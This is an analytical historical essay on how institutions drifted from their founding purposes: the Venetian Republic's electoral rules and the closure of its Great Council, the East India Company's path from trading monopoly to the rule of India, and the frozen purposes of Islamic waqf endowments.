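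*64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) examines the last round of the doge's election, in which the winner needed 25 of 41 votes. Majority voting can go in circles, with voters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the loser can always ask for another vote. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a large enough majority requirement prevents this if voters' opinions cluster in a suitable way. If opinions vary along *n* dimensions, the required share is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*, which rises with *n* but never reaches 64 per cent. Coggins and Perali found that Venice's requirement, 61 per cent, agrees with the formula. On these assumptions, no rival could have won 25 votes from the same electors against the new doge, so his opponents had little reason to reopen the matter.

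The Venetians cannot have known this, and Caplin and Nalebuff's result is about large electorates, not committees of 41. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest a simpler explanation for the number, which is that it may have ensured that a doge had at least one supporter from outside the 24 families that tradition counted as the founders of Venice. The number may fit the formula by luck, or because the Venetians had many years of trial and error with committees.

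The procedure kept doges from founding dynasties, as the ban on princes required. Of the 75 doges elected under it, only two succeeded a member of their own family, in both cases a brother. The electors also preferred old men, which made the life term much less dangerous because voters could expect it to be short. Doges served for an average of 6.85 years after 1268, compared with 11.35 before, while English monarchs in the same period averaged almost twenty.

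Seventy of the 75 doges came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. The lots and ballots used to elect the doge stopped any one family from keeping the office, but did not widen the group of families that shared it.

### The closing of the Great Council

In the thirteenth century new families could still join the ruling class. To measure how easily, Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the surviving membership lists of the Great Council between 1261 and 1296 and sorted them by family. In the 1260s, 162 families were represented, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the 1290s, 47 of the 162 had dropped out, and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. The Caroso family had risen from no seats to 28th place, and the Falier, who had already provided two doges, had fallen from sixth to seventeenth.

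Puga and Trefler think that trade drove this movement, largely through a contract called the *colleganza*. Usually an investor in Venice put up all the money for a voyage, bore any losses and took three-quarters of any profit. The merchant who sailed with the goods took the rest. A poor man willing to risk shipwreck and pirates could therefore become rich, and his family could expect a seat on the council.

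The established families tried to stop this. Four proposals to restrict membership failed between 1286 and 1296, but on 28 February 1297 the council passed one. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years would keep his seat if 12 members of the Council of Forty approved. Newcomers faced higher barriers, which later laws raised further. In 1319 the council stopped electing new members, and in 1323 it limited seats to men whose fathers and grandfathers had held them. Venetians call the whole process the *Serrata*, or closure.

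The closure made the council bigger, from an average of 415 members before 1297 to about 950 by 1323. Of the 257 families on it in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the reform. Frederic Lane, a leading historian of Venice, thought the change had helped the city at a time when factions were tearing other Italian cities apart. In his view, it gave ambitious men a guaranteed share of power, and with so many families on the council, a feud between any two was unlikely to split the whole nobility.

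Puga and Trefler interpret the same enlargement as a bribe. In their model, the members of a council can safely close it once they are strong enough to defeat the people they shut out. If control of the state's forces makes each member worth *k* outsiders in a fight, the closure holds when *k* times the number of members exceeds the number of men who had hoped to join. Trade had made the rich more numerous, which brought the council closer to this point. But the insiders also wanted to keep outsiders away from the best trade, which would anger many more people. They therefore let in the richest of their potential enemies first and restricted trade afterwards.

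The revolts of the period give this reading some support. In 1300 a commoner named Bocconio forced his way into the council chamber with eleven companions while a crowd waited outside, and the authorities hanged him. The rising of 1310 is harder to interpret because its leaders, including Bajamonte Tiepolo, came from old noble families that the closure had not excluded. Historians disagree about whether they were fighting the closure or their personal rivals.

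The main evidence on trade is 381 surviving colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. Commoners, meaning men from families without a council seat, took part in 51 per cent of those from 1241 to 1261 and 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323. In 1324 a new law stopped merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners appear in only one of the 34 contracts from 1324 onwards, but all 34 come from one notary, a priest named Felice de Merlis. In his earlier contracts, from 1317 to 1323, commoners appear in 7 out of 44. His records also show a decline, but the numbers are small.

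The galley trade offers stronger evidence, because the council wrote the exclusion of non-nobles into its rules. Galleys carried the most valuable cargoes, such as silk and spices. In the 1320s the state took over the convoys and began to auction the use of each ship, and only nobles could bid. At first many noble families took part, but by 1500 one family commonly held every share in a galley. These families had captured the trade and were using public ships for private profit. Some colluded to lower the price of wool in Valencia and raise it in Venice, and the families increasingly resisted lending the galleys to the state in wartime.

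Puga and Trefler also traced who benefited, using 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599. They scored a family higher the more often it married into other high-scoring families. Every family in the top tenth by this measure in the fifteenth century had been in the top quarter by council seats before 1297. Twelve of these leading families accounted for half of the galley trade between 1495 and 1529. None of the families that the enlargement had brought in became important. Clan size may explain part of this pattern, because a clan with many sons would have had more seats and more weddings without being more powerful. But size does not explain the leading families' share of the galley trade, and the evidence that a few old families were at the top is convincing overall.

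Lane and his critics disagree partly about which years to look at. Between 1297 and about 1310, the reform let in far more families than it shut out. After 1323, almost nobody could join the Great Council, and families left it only about a ninth as often as before. Both changes were part of the same settlement, and admitting so many families early on made the later exclusion easier to enforce.

### A nobility that ran out of nobles

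A seat on the Great Council guaranteed a family's rank but not its income. After the plague of 1348 and a series of wars with Genoa, many nobles were poor, and they used their votes to get paid posts. The richest families had been handing out government jobs to their clients. In 1367, on the fifth attempt, the poorer nobles passed a law requiring the Great Council to approve candidates for these jobs. The historian Donald Queller called the resulting system "welfare jobs for poor nobles".

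If noble rank brought a salary, officials had to know exactly who was noble. Laws excluded illegitimate sons in 1367 and the sons of low-born mothers in 1422. Officials registered every noble birth from 1506 and every noble marriage from 1526, in registers that became known as the Golden Book. The general assembly of the people, which had once elected the doge, survived only as a formality. Councillors used to present each new doge to the crowd with the words "if it pleases you". They left the phrase out when they presented Foscari in 1423, and the republic abolished the assembly that year.

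Because the Venetian nobility admitted only its own sons, it could shrink but could hardly grow. The council had more than 2,500 members in the early sixteenth century. Plague killed many nobles, and families often let only one son marry to avoid dividing their property. In 1646, needing money for a war with the Ottomans over Crete, the republic began to sell noble rank for about 100,000 ducats per family, and more than a hundred families bought it over the next seventy years. This was the first large intake since the closure, and the newcomers qualified by wealth, as earlier entrants had in the thirteenth century, but it did not reverse the decline. In 1775 the council offered places to forty families from the mainland, but few applied. By the end of the republic there were only about 1,100 adult noblemen.

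In the spring of 1797 Napoleon Bonaparte's army reached the edge of the lagoon, and he demanded that Venice give up its constitution. The Great Council met on 12 May without the 600 members it needed for a valid decision, but it voted anyway. Its members voted 512 in favour, with fewer than forty against or abstaining, to accept the abdication of Doge Ludovico Manin, whose family had bought its rank in 1651, and to dissolve the Council. Blackstone had called a corporation's surrender of its rights a kind of suicide, though Venice surrendered under threat of bombardment. Afterwards crowds of commoners, who had had no vote for centuries, rioted in support of the republic.

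### The admirers and the myth

Gasparo Contarini, a Venetian nobleman and later a cardinal, wrote the best-known praise of Venice's constitution, *De magistratibus et republica Venetorum* (1543). He held that Venice combined the three classic forms of government, with the doge as its monarchy, the Senate as its aristocracy and the Great Council as its democracy. He credited this arrangement to ancestors who had cared more for the public good than for their own glory.

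The English political writer James Harrington went further in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), his plan for a republic in England after the execution of Charles I. He thought that good laws could protect a state from the faults of its citizens, and gave the example of two girls sharing a cake. If one cuts it and the other chooses first, they will get equal pieces however greedy they are. In the same way, a senate should propose laws and a separate assembly should decide on them. Property also had to be spread widely enough that no small group could dominate, and officials had to rotate. Harrington cited Venice, which he believed had lasted a thousand years without decaying, and concluded that a well-ordered commonwealth could, as far as internal causes went, be "as immortal or long-lived as the world".

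Venice lasted another 141 years, until a French army ended the republic. Harrington had promised it safety only from internal causes, so his defenders can say that the conquest does not refute him. But his thousand years included legendary ones, and even a real thousand would not show that a state can last forever. He also missed internal signs of trouble, since the republic had begun selling seats ten years before he wrote. He knew that most Venetians had no share in the government. He explained that the state had at first included everyone, and that those now outside it had either chosen to stay out or been conquered. The laws of 1297 to 1323 contradict him, because they shut out Venetians who plainly wanted to get in.

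Modern historians call this tradition the "myth of Venice". Puga and Trefler describe its strongest form as the claim that the nobles ruled selflessly for everyone and that the closure changed little. Queller attacked the myth in *The Venetian Patriciate* (1986), which describes many nobles who dodged expensive duties, bought votes and fought over salaries. The myth still has believers. One web page, *The Most Serene Republic of Venice*, ranks Venice second only to Sparta among the longest-lasting "substantially democratic" governments, although only about one per cent of the population could vote after the closure. The page also suggests that the voting system may have helped Venice make good decisions.

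Venice had no serious internal violence for more than four centuries after 1355, although critics have shown that its nobles were not selfless. Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016), in *Constraining Elites*, offer a way to explain this stability without assuming virtue. They argue that limits on a ruling class have to be self-enforcing, and they list dispersed power, complicated elections, short terms and oaths among the limits that constrained the Venetian nobles. Even a selfish noble family had reason to oppose a hereditary doge, because he would have taken power from every other family.

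The council's members had no similar incentive to protect outsiders, because if they voted to reopen the council they would have to share its jobs and galleys. Venice therefore kept its ban on princely rule until the republic dissolved itself, but lost the openness that had helped produce the ban.

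## The East India Company, from trading charter to government of India

The East India Company's purpose was written down from the start, whereas historians have to infer the Venetian Republic's. On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the time their successors gave up the last of that trade in 1834, they ruled or dominated most of India.

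### A privilege with an end date

Dutch merchants had sent two large expeditions to Java in the 1590s, and London merchants feared losing the Asian trade to them. The Londoners met in September 1599 to form a company, but Elizabeth I made them wait fifteen months because she was negotiating peace with Spain, which also ruled Portugal and claimed the route round Africa. According to *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), the corporation she eventually created had 216 founding members, who would elect a governor and twenty-four managers, later called directors, every year.

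*Charter of the East India Company* reprints Elizabeth's reasons for granting the charter. She wanted to promote the honour of the nation, the wealth of her people, "the increase of our navigation" and lawful trade. The Company could make rules for its members and staff and punish offenders with fines or prison, but Ilbert compares these powers to the by-laws of ordinary towns and trading bodies. Elizabeth did not expressly allow the Company to make war or treaties, as the Dutch government did for its own East India company in 1602.

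According to the official abstract on British History Online, the Crown could also end the monopoly on two years' notice if it was not profitable to the realm, and Elizabeth promised another fifteen years if it was. James I removed the time limit in 1609 but kept a right to cancel on three years' notice. An earlier edition of *The Government of India* records a similar clause in the charters of the 1690s.

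The government finally gave the Company notice in 1698. It needed money for its debts, so Parliament authorised a rival company whose backers lent the state £2 million, and the old Company was to stop trading in 1701. The old Company survived by buying into its rival. AM Digital's *Thematic Areas* notes that its shareholders subscribed heavily to the new company, and the two merged in 1709. In law, the surviving corporation was the new company under a changed name, so the 274-year lifespan attributed to the Company combines the lives of two corporations.

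### Money that nobody could withdraw

Perpetual succession let the corporation outlast its members, but it did not keep their money in the business. At first, investors put money into a stock for a set number of years, after which the Company sold everything and paid them back. This worked much better for funding a voyage to buy pepper than for funding a fort.

The Company raised its first lasting stock in 1657. Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, thinks Oliver Cromwell's charter of that year, now lost, probably did not make the capital permanent, although historians often credit it with doing so. The stock's terms let investors withdraw their money in December 1664. Nobody did, partly because dividends had by then equalled everything they had paid in, and those who wanted to leave had sold their shares. New terms in March 1665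 ended the individual right to withdraw, although a majority of shareholders could still vote to close the stock. By 1671 a small group had bought enough shares to defeat such a vote.

The Company still had to pay for forts and dividends from the same profits. A royal default in 1672 ruined the goldsmiths who had acted as London's bankers, and people who no longer trusted them lent to the Company instead. With this borrowed money it could build forts and still pay its shareholders. Jennings dates the end of the process to 1678. The 1665 terms survive only in an editor's summary, but the ledgers support this account, which has better evidence behind it than the guess about Cromwell's charter.

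The Company called its forts and other fixed property "dead stock". Its total spending on them rose from £216,483 in 1678 to £719,465 in 1685, almost twice what the shareholders had paid in. In solving a problem about dividends and withdrawals, investors had also made it possible to finance a government.

### The first powers of government

The Company's early political powers came from the English king and usually saved him money. Charles II's charter of 1661 let the Company send out warships and soldiers, choose their commanders, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. According to *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*, it could also judge everyone who lived in its settlements, not only its own staff. In return, the king got armed protection for English trade without paying for it. That year he also arranged for the Company to supply his contractor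 with 250 tons of saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, every year.

Charles acquired Bombay through his marriage contract with the Portuguese princess Catherine of Braganza, as McCord recounts. His government found it a "great burthen and expense", and in 1668 he passed it to the Company for a rent of £10 a year. (Some historians date the grant to 1669.) The grant gave the Company "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port. In 1677 he let the Company mint its own coins for its settlements.

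When the Company sued Thomas Sandys in 1683 for preparing an unlicensed voyage, his lawyers objected that its powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court ruled for the Company but held that its authority came from the king.

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a political body long before 1757, contrary to the familiar story that a trading firm became a government by accident around then. It taxed people, looked after public health, planted colonies and fought wars, and its leaders thought seriously about the authority this required. The directors' letters strongly support him. In 1689 they told their council at Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it "must make us a nation in India".

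In 1686, under Sir Josiah Child, the Company's directors sent ships and soldiers to start a war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and force better terms from it. The Company lost, and in 1690 the emperor Aurangzeb let it resume its trade after it apologised and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

Stern's evidence shows that the directors in London wanted territory and taxes seventy years before they got Bengal, which rules out a story in which peaceful merchants lost control of warlike employees. This does not mean the directors were keeping to the founding purpose, since Elizabeth had chartered a trading voyage and its successors. Stern's argument moves the start of the drift from that purpose back to the reign of Charles II and puts much of the responsibility on the king and the directors. It explains less about why the Company's rule later grew so large, because Child's directors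 governed a few ports and could not beat the Mughals, and the men who conquered Bengal did not wait for orders from London.

### Servants half a year away

The Company's directors met three times a week, but a letter to India took five to eight months. By the time they learned that an employee had disobeyed, discussed it and replied, he might already have gone home rich.

*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman 2006) reconstructs 4,572 Company voyages from ships' logs and other records to examine what employees did with this freedom. Officers and crew had some cargo space for their own goods. When the Company stopped trading between Asian ports on its own account in about 1680, captains took up that trade for private profit. A captain ordered to load cargo and sail home would instead stay and trade from port to port. The *Princess Amelia*, which sailed in the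 early 1720s, visited ports in Borneo, Java, Arabia, India and China, some of them more than once.

The directors tried to stop their men from dealing in the Company's goods by requiring oaths and bonds. Edward Barlow, a mate who later became a private trader himself, wrote that he and his colleagues had sworn the oath and pledged £500 or £1,000. He left it to their consciences to judge how well they had kept the oath. The Company leased most of its ships, and the fees it owed when they were late may have reached 36 per cent of profits in some seasons.

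The captains' disobedience still helped the Company in the long run. Erikson and Bearman mapped the routes and found that the captains' detours had joined separate regional markets into one network, which the Company could control by the 1760s. They doubt that the directors planned this, because the directors complained about the detours for a century.

Hejeebu (2005), however, argues in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* that salaries and bonds did little to keep employees in line, while private trade did much more, because dismissal meant losing the chance to make a fortune in Asia. The two accounts are compatible, since people can abuse a privilege and still fear losing it. But the threat of dismissal works only if keeping the job is worth more than what an employee can gain by breaking the rules.

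In Bengal, private trade also drew the Company into politics. A Mughal grant of 1717 exempted the Company's goods from customs duties, and its employees used the exemption for their own goods. The *nawab*, the ruler of Bengal, lost revenue, and Indian merchants had to compete with men who paid no duties.

### From Plassey to the taxes of Bengal

In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta after quarrels over its fortifications and the misuse of its tax exemption. The Company's council at Madras sent Robert Clive to recover it, which he did in January 1757. Clive and the officials in Calcutta then went well beyond that task by making a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held back his troops when the armies met at Plassey in June. Mir Jafar became nawab, and the directors in London found out months later.

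The Company received compensation and land around Calcutta. Clive received about £234,000, and in 1759 Mir Jafar also granted him the rent that the Company owed for that land, about £27,000 a year, so the Company now paid rent to its own employee. The threat of dismissal can hardly have frightened men who saw that they might make a fortune in one summer.

The next war arose more directly from private trade. In 1760 the Company's officials replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. He complained that Company men were trading inside Bengal without paying duties, and in 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed their advantage. Most of the Calcutta council, whose members were traders themselves, refused to accept the change. The Company's army defeated Mir Qasim and his allies at Buxar in October 1764. His allies included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, who by then had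 very little power.

In August 1765 Clive, now governor, obtained from the emperor the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The emperor was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year, and the Company would keep what remained after paying him, the nawab and the army. In 1759 Clive had suggested to the British minister William Pitt that so large a dominion might be too much for a trading company. In 1765 he wrote, "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name".

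Before the grant, the Company had always paid for Asian goods largely with silver and gold from Europe. Now it could use Bengal's taxes to buy cloth there, sell the cloth in London and pay dividends from the proceeds. Shareholders responded by raising the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766, and voted for 12.5 per cent the next year before Parliament stopped them. The government also wanted a share, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. The shareholders and the government were the people in London best placed to restrain the Company, and both now had reasons to want the revenue kept high.

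### The famine of 1769–70

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and by the middle of 1770 people were dying of hunger and disease in enormous numbers. Nobody counted the dead, but Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Many later writers repeated a figure of ten million deaths, which came from applying that fraction to a guessed population of thirty million. The historian Rajat Datta has argued for about 1.2 million, because the famine was much worse in some districts than in others. The higher figure deserves little confidence because it rests on an official's impression and an uncertain population.

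Hastings reported that the Company's net revenue collections were about 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69, 13.1 million in 1769–70, 14.0 million in 1770–71, the worst year of the famine, and 15.7 million in 1771–72, or 15.3 million after deducting unpaid balances. He observed that if a third of the people had died, revenue should have fallen to match. It had not, because the collectors had "violently kept up" the old amount. One method was to charge the survivors in a village for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

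The Company set the total tax demand in Bengal and had little reason to lower it, though it did not cause the drought. Earlier rulers had also taxed heavily, and some of the men who pressed peasants for payment in 1770 were Indian officials and landholders under Company supervision. The Company's dividend had reached 12.5 per cent by 1771.

### Adam Smith on merchants who rule

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the Company governed badly because its interests as ruler and as merchant conflicted. A ruler draws his revenue from the country's income, so he should want its people to be rich. He gains if European goods are cheap in India and Indian goods sell for a high price there. But a merchant trading between Europe and India gains by buying Indian goods cheaply, selling European goods at high prices and keeping out competitors who would offer better terms.

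Bengal's revenue was worth more than its trade, so a sensible owner might have started to act like a ruler. Adam Smith thought merchants could not do this, because they treated government as an appendage to their business. Shareholders also had little reason to care how well the company governed. Many bought stock for the vote that came with it, which helped them find a friend or relation a post in India. Each official there hoped to leave with his fortune as soon as he could, and after that, Smith wrote, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. Smith blamed their situation, not their characters, and thought others in their place would have behaved no better.

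Adam Smith suspected that the Company's servants helped turn a shortage into a famine by restricting the rice trade. The evidence for this is mixed, but the tax records support his wider argument. A ruler who expected to live off Bengal for fifty years would probably have waived taxes in 1770 to keep farmers alive and on their land.

Erikson and Bearman contrast their findings with Smith's because the dishonest captains they studied created markets that benefited many people. The outcomes probably differed because a merchant in Canton or Mocha could refuse a bad offer from an English captain, while a weaver or peasant in Bengal found it much harder to refuse men who also controlled the courts, the soldiers and the taxes.

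### Burke on power as a trust

Edmund Burke, the politician and writer, defended the Company's chartered rights in the 1760s. By 1783 he had spent years reading its records and changed his mind. On 1 December that year he spoke in the Commons for Charles James Fox's bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament.

The Company's defenders said that its charter was a right that Parliament had confirmed and the Company had paid for, so Parliament could not honestly take it back. Burke replied that Magna Carta limited power, whereas the Company's charter created power over other people and a monopoly against them. He argued that nobody holds such power purely for his own benefit. He called it a trust, and said that it is "the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". In his view, the trust ends if the holder abandons the purpose for which he received the power.

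Burke thought a charter should be set aside only if four conditions were met: the interest at stake was important, the abuse was great, the abuse was habitual, and the body was incapable of curing it. He then tried to show that the Company met all four. Blackstone had already written that a corporation could forfeit its charter by abusing its powers, but he thought it owed its duty to the founder's purpose. Burke held the Company answerable for the welfare of the people it governed, whom Elizabeth's charter had never mentioned.

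His opponents objected, with good reason, that the bill might take India from a company that exploited it and give it to a party that would do the same. It named seven commissioners, all allies of Fox and his partners in government, and gave them control of a vast number of jobs. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy.

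### Parliament's first corrections

Parliament had first stepped in ten years earlier because the Company had run out of money. Its armies cost more than expected, and in 1772 it asked the government for a loan. Parliament granted the loan in 1773 and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general at Calcutta with a council of four, and a royal court independent of the Company. Hastings took the new post, but he had only one of the five votes, and for two years three councillors newly arrived from England outvoted him.

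The Act also barred the governments of Madras and Bombay from starting wars without Calcutta's consent, except in an emergency or on special orders from London. In 1775, without Calcutta's approval, Bombay signed a treaty that committed it to one side of a succession dispute among the Marathas, the strongest power in western India. The resulting war lasted until 1782.

The Commons called for Hastings's removal that year. The Company agreed in August but reversed its decision in October, arguing that wartime was a bad time to replace him. Srivastava (2022) points out in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* that fighting had made an official harder to dismiss.

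William Pitt the Younger, whose government replaced Fox's, passed a milder Act in August 1784. Six commissioners, known as the Board of Control, would supervise the Company's political and military business. The directors kept control of the trade and, crucially for them, most of the appointments. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved.

### The Act against conquest

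In the Act of 1784, Parliament also stated clearly that to "pursue schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India" was repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of the nation. It repeated the words in 1793, but over the next sixty years the Company conquered most of the subcontinent.

Srivastava presents Hastings as the first to carry on despite the Act, but the example given, his interference at Delhi in June 1784, came two months before the Act passed. News of the Act could have reached him only shortly before he left India in February 1785, so his successors are better evidence.

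Under Pitt's India Act of 1784, the governor-general could begin a war without orders from London only if someone had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the Company or a ruler it had promised by treaty to defend. In December 1789 Tipu Sultan of Mysore attacked Travancore, a Company ally. Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, went to war within the terms of the Act, and in 1792 Tipu had to give up half his territory to the Company and its allies.

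Each new treaty of protection widened the exception. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, used such treaties systematically. An Indian ruler would accept a force of Company troops, pay for it and give up control of his foreign policy. If he fell behind with the payments, the Company could take land instead, as it did from the ruler of Awadh in 1801. If a neighbour threatened him, the Company had to defend him under the treaty. Britain was also at war with France for most of this time, so an official could describe almost any independent Indian army as a possible French ally.

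The people in London who were meant to enforce the declaration depended on the officials in India it was supposed to restrain. In 1784 Parliament told the Company to cut unnecessary posts, but the directors admitted to Hastings that they often could not discover what these posts were worth, and they left the details to him. It was harder still to judge from London whether an army 6,000 miles away was preparing to attack. The directors objected to the cost of Wellesley's wars, and he eventually lost their confidence and went home. But a recall came after the conquest, and the Company seldom gave back much of the land. Ministers on the Board of Control sometimes favoured expansion themselves. An official who won territory could expect honours at home, and Indian taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

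### Whose sovereignty?

Parliament had assumed in its declaration that it could command the Company, but this was uncertain for much of the century. Ilbert traces British authority in India both to the Crown and Parliament and to the Mughal emperor and other Indian rulers. The Company could use either source against the other. In the seventeenth century its directors told their agents to take Mughal grants in the Company's name, not the English nation's.

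Srivastava traced how the Company described its own authority through the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava argues that the Company first treated its authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown, and after conquering Bengal came to treat it as its own right. Wars drove the change, because the Company had to state its claims whenever it negotiated a peace. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", and he mentioned no grant from anyone. A 1698 petition had used the phrase "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but when the directors resisted the Regulating Act, they wrote of their "rights".

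On this account, the British state responded by adopting a stricter idea of sovereignty. It had long tolerated overlapping authorities, although Hobbes had insisted a century earlier that sovereign power could not be divided. In 1773 the Commons resolved that territory and powers the Company had won "of right belong to the State". Burke argued the same when he led the prosecution of Hastings, whose trial before the Lords opened in 1788. Hastings had claimed that his powers over the ruler of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British Act. Burke answered that Parliament had never given away supreme power and could not have. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

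The vocabulary changed less neatly than this suggests. The directors were already claiming in the 1680s that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales, which fits Stern's view better. The petition of 1772–73 still relied on the charter, and in 1783 the directors complained again of losing their "rights and privileges", so the older word had not disappeared. Minutes of meetings can show what the Company claimed, but they are weaker evidence of why ministers acted. The Company's request for a loan explains the timing of the 1773 Act more simply. Srivastava is more convincing on the result. By the end of the century, British politicians no longer thought they could leave it unclear who ruled Bengal.

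### Losing the trade and keeping the government

Parliament now renewed the Company's powers for twenty years at a time, and removed some of them at most renewals. The Act of 1813 affirmed the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories and opened trade with India to other British merchants, but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. The Act of 1833 ended the Company's commercial business entirely. Private traders now carried on the trade for which Elizabeth had chartered the Company, while the Company kept the government of India, which her charter had not granted. The Act required it to hold its territories "in trust" for the Crown, which was close to what Burke had argued fifty years before.

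The Act protected the Company's shareholders by guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid from Indian revenues. The Company no longer traded, and its shareholders now drew their income from taxes on people who had no vote in it.

In 1853 Parliament took away the directors' right to fill civil posts in India and opened the posts to competitive examination. After the Company's Indian soldiers revolted in 1857, an Act of 1858 transferred its remaining powers to the Crown. The Company then had no army, territory or business, and existed mainly to distribute the dividend until Parliament bought out its stock at twice face value and dissolved the Company on 1 June 1874.

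## Endowments bound by a dead founder's instructions

The East India Company could turn from a trader into a government because kings and Parliament kept rewriting its powers. Other founders tried to prevent such changes by leaving nobody with the authority to make them. For about a thousand years, founders in the Middle East usually did this with a *waqf*, an endowment under Islamic law.

### Property frozen for ever

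An owner created a waqf by giving up land or buildings and dedicating the income for ever to a named use, such as a mosque, a hospital, a guild's picnics or the care of storks. A caretaker, the *mutawalli*, managed the property and carried out the founder's deed, and a local judge supervised him. The economist Timur Kuran (2001) explains in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* that the traditional waqf was not a legal person. The caretaker sued and answered lawsuits in his own name. Unlike Blackstone's corporations, the waqf therefore had no members who could elect successors or make by-laws, and only its property and deed continued.

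*Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (Kuran 2013) describes a custom in which a founder tried to make his deed permanent by suing to change it, so that the court's refusal would set a precedent.

Piety was only one motive for founding a waqf. A waqf also protected wealth, because rulers often seized private fortunes but looked impious if they seized a waqf. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over hundreds of villages that belonged to waqfs, which caused so much resentment that his son gave them back. A founder could also appoint himself caretaker, hire his relatives and get round the Quran's fixed inheritance shares. Of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 75 per cent supported the founder's family along with some public service, 7 per cent served only the family, and 18 per cent were purely charitable. The law therefore often protected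 a partly private purpose, though this was not capture, because the founders intended it.

A great deal of property ended up in waqfs. In Anatolia, by Kuran's figures, they received about 27 per cent of tax revenue in the 1530s and about the same share in the seventeenth century.

### Kuran's case against the frozen deed

Kuran calls the governing principle "static perpetuity". He argues that it protected the assets but tied them to services their founders had chosen centuries earlier. His invented example is an endowment for a caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants. If the trade route moved, the caretaker could not spend the income on a port, or even on another inn along the new route. Once an endowment's purpose failed completely, its income went to the poor. This prevented total waste, but spending on poor relief grew whenever other endowments failed, whether or not the poor needed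 more.

Hurrem, the wife of Suleiman the Magnificent, founded a charitable complex in Jerusalem in 1552 and gave it 26 villages, 11 flour mills and much else to support a soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels. In 1789 some of its employees wanted to hire a money changer because they were handling more money. The caretaker decided against it because the 237-year-old deed did not provide for one. Worshippers at certain Anatolian mosques were still praying for the health of the reigning sultan half a century after Turkey abolished the monarchy.

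A deed could authorise changes in advance, but usually only a limited number of them. If it allowed the caretaker to exchange one property for a better one, he could do so once, but he could not then exchange the new property.

*Cash waqfs*, which lent out money and spent the interest, could move their capital from one borrower to another, but their founders often fixed the interest rate. One eighteenth-century deed required loans at exactly 10 per cent, and only to merchants from the town of Amasya. In Bursa, market rates rose above the fixed ones, so caretakers, who were best placed to borrow at the fixed rate, took loans from their own waqfs and lent the money at a profit to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century.

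By the middle of the nineteenth century, residents of big cities wanted sewers, street lighting and water piped to their homes. Waqfs could seldom pool their money for such projects unless their founders had allowed it. Istanbul got a modern municipality in 1856 and Tunis in 1858, and these bodies began to take over the work. Kuran considers this the strongest evidence for his argument. It is good evidence that the waqfs could not keep up, but he acknowledges that Western governments promoted the municipalities too, partly to gain influence over the cities. These governments also disliked waqfs for keeping desirable property off the market.

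### How far judges could bend a deed

The historian Miriam Hoexter, in *The Idea of Charity*, disputes the view that Islamic law is rigid. Jurists knew that buildings decay and towns grow, so in exceptional cases they let a caretaker lease a property permanently or exchange it for money or another property. Her later study of Ottoman Algiers, *Adaptation to changing circumstances* (1997), found that in the last decades of Ottoman rule the city's largest public foundation used both methods even for property in good condition, provided the foundation gained.

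Some judges overrode the endowment deed. In one case in Anchassi and Gleave's *Ottoman Fatwās on the Substitution of Defunct Endowment Properties* (2024), a deputy judge in Cairo allowed an exchange of property that the deed expressly forbade, and an Ottoman jurist of the late eighteenth century defended his decision.

These examples show that practice was looser than the deeds, but most of them concern the endowments' assets rather than their purpose. A caretaker who exchanged a ruined shop for a sound one still had to spend the rent on the same soup kitchen. Kuran also replies that every change needed a judge's approval and risked a lawsuit, often from relatives who had hoped to inherit the property. Caretakers must have given up on many useful changes without trying them, and those changes don't appear in the court records. That is plausible, but it means nobody can measure the loss.

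Flexibility also caused problems. Kuran (2023), in *Waqf Corruption and Its Degradation of Civic Life*, reports that judges commonly withheld permission for a change until someone bribed them. An Ottoman order reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Egyptian Waqfs Under the Ottomans* prohibited exchanges of waqf property in Egypt after many waqfs had given up property on the grounds that it was in ruins. In Algiers, according to Hoexter, the government sent the poor of Mecca and Medina only part of the income that founders had left them, and spent some of the rest on other public needs. The people who lost the money had no say in this, though the other needs may have been real.

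Reformers have since given caretakers much wider powers. A modern waqf is a corporation, usually with a board that can change its services and even its goals.

### English law and the dead hand

England had similar endowments. Kuran cites the legal scholar Monica Gaudiosi, who thought the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would have passed as a waqf deed if they had been in Arabic.

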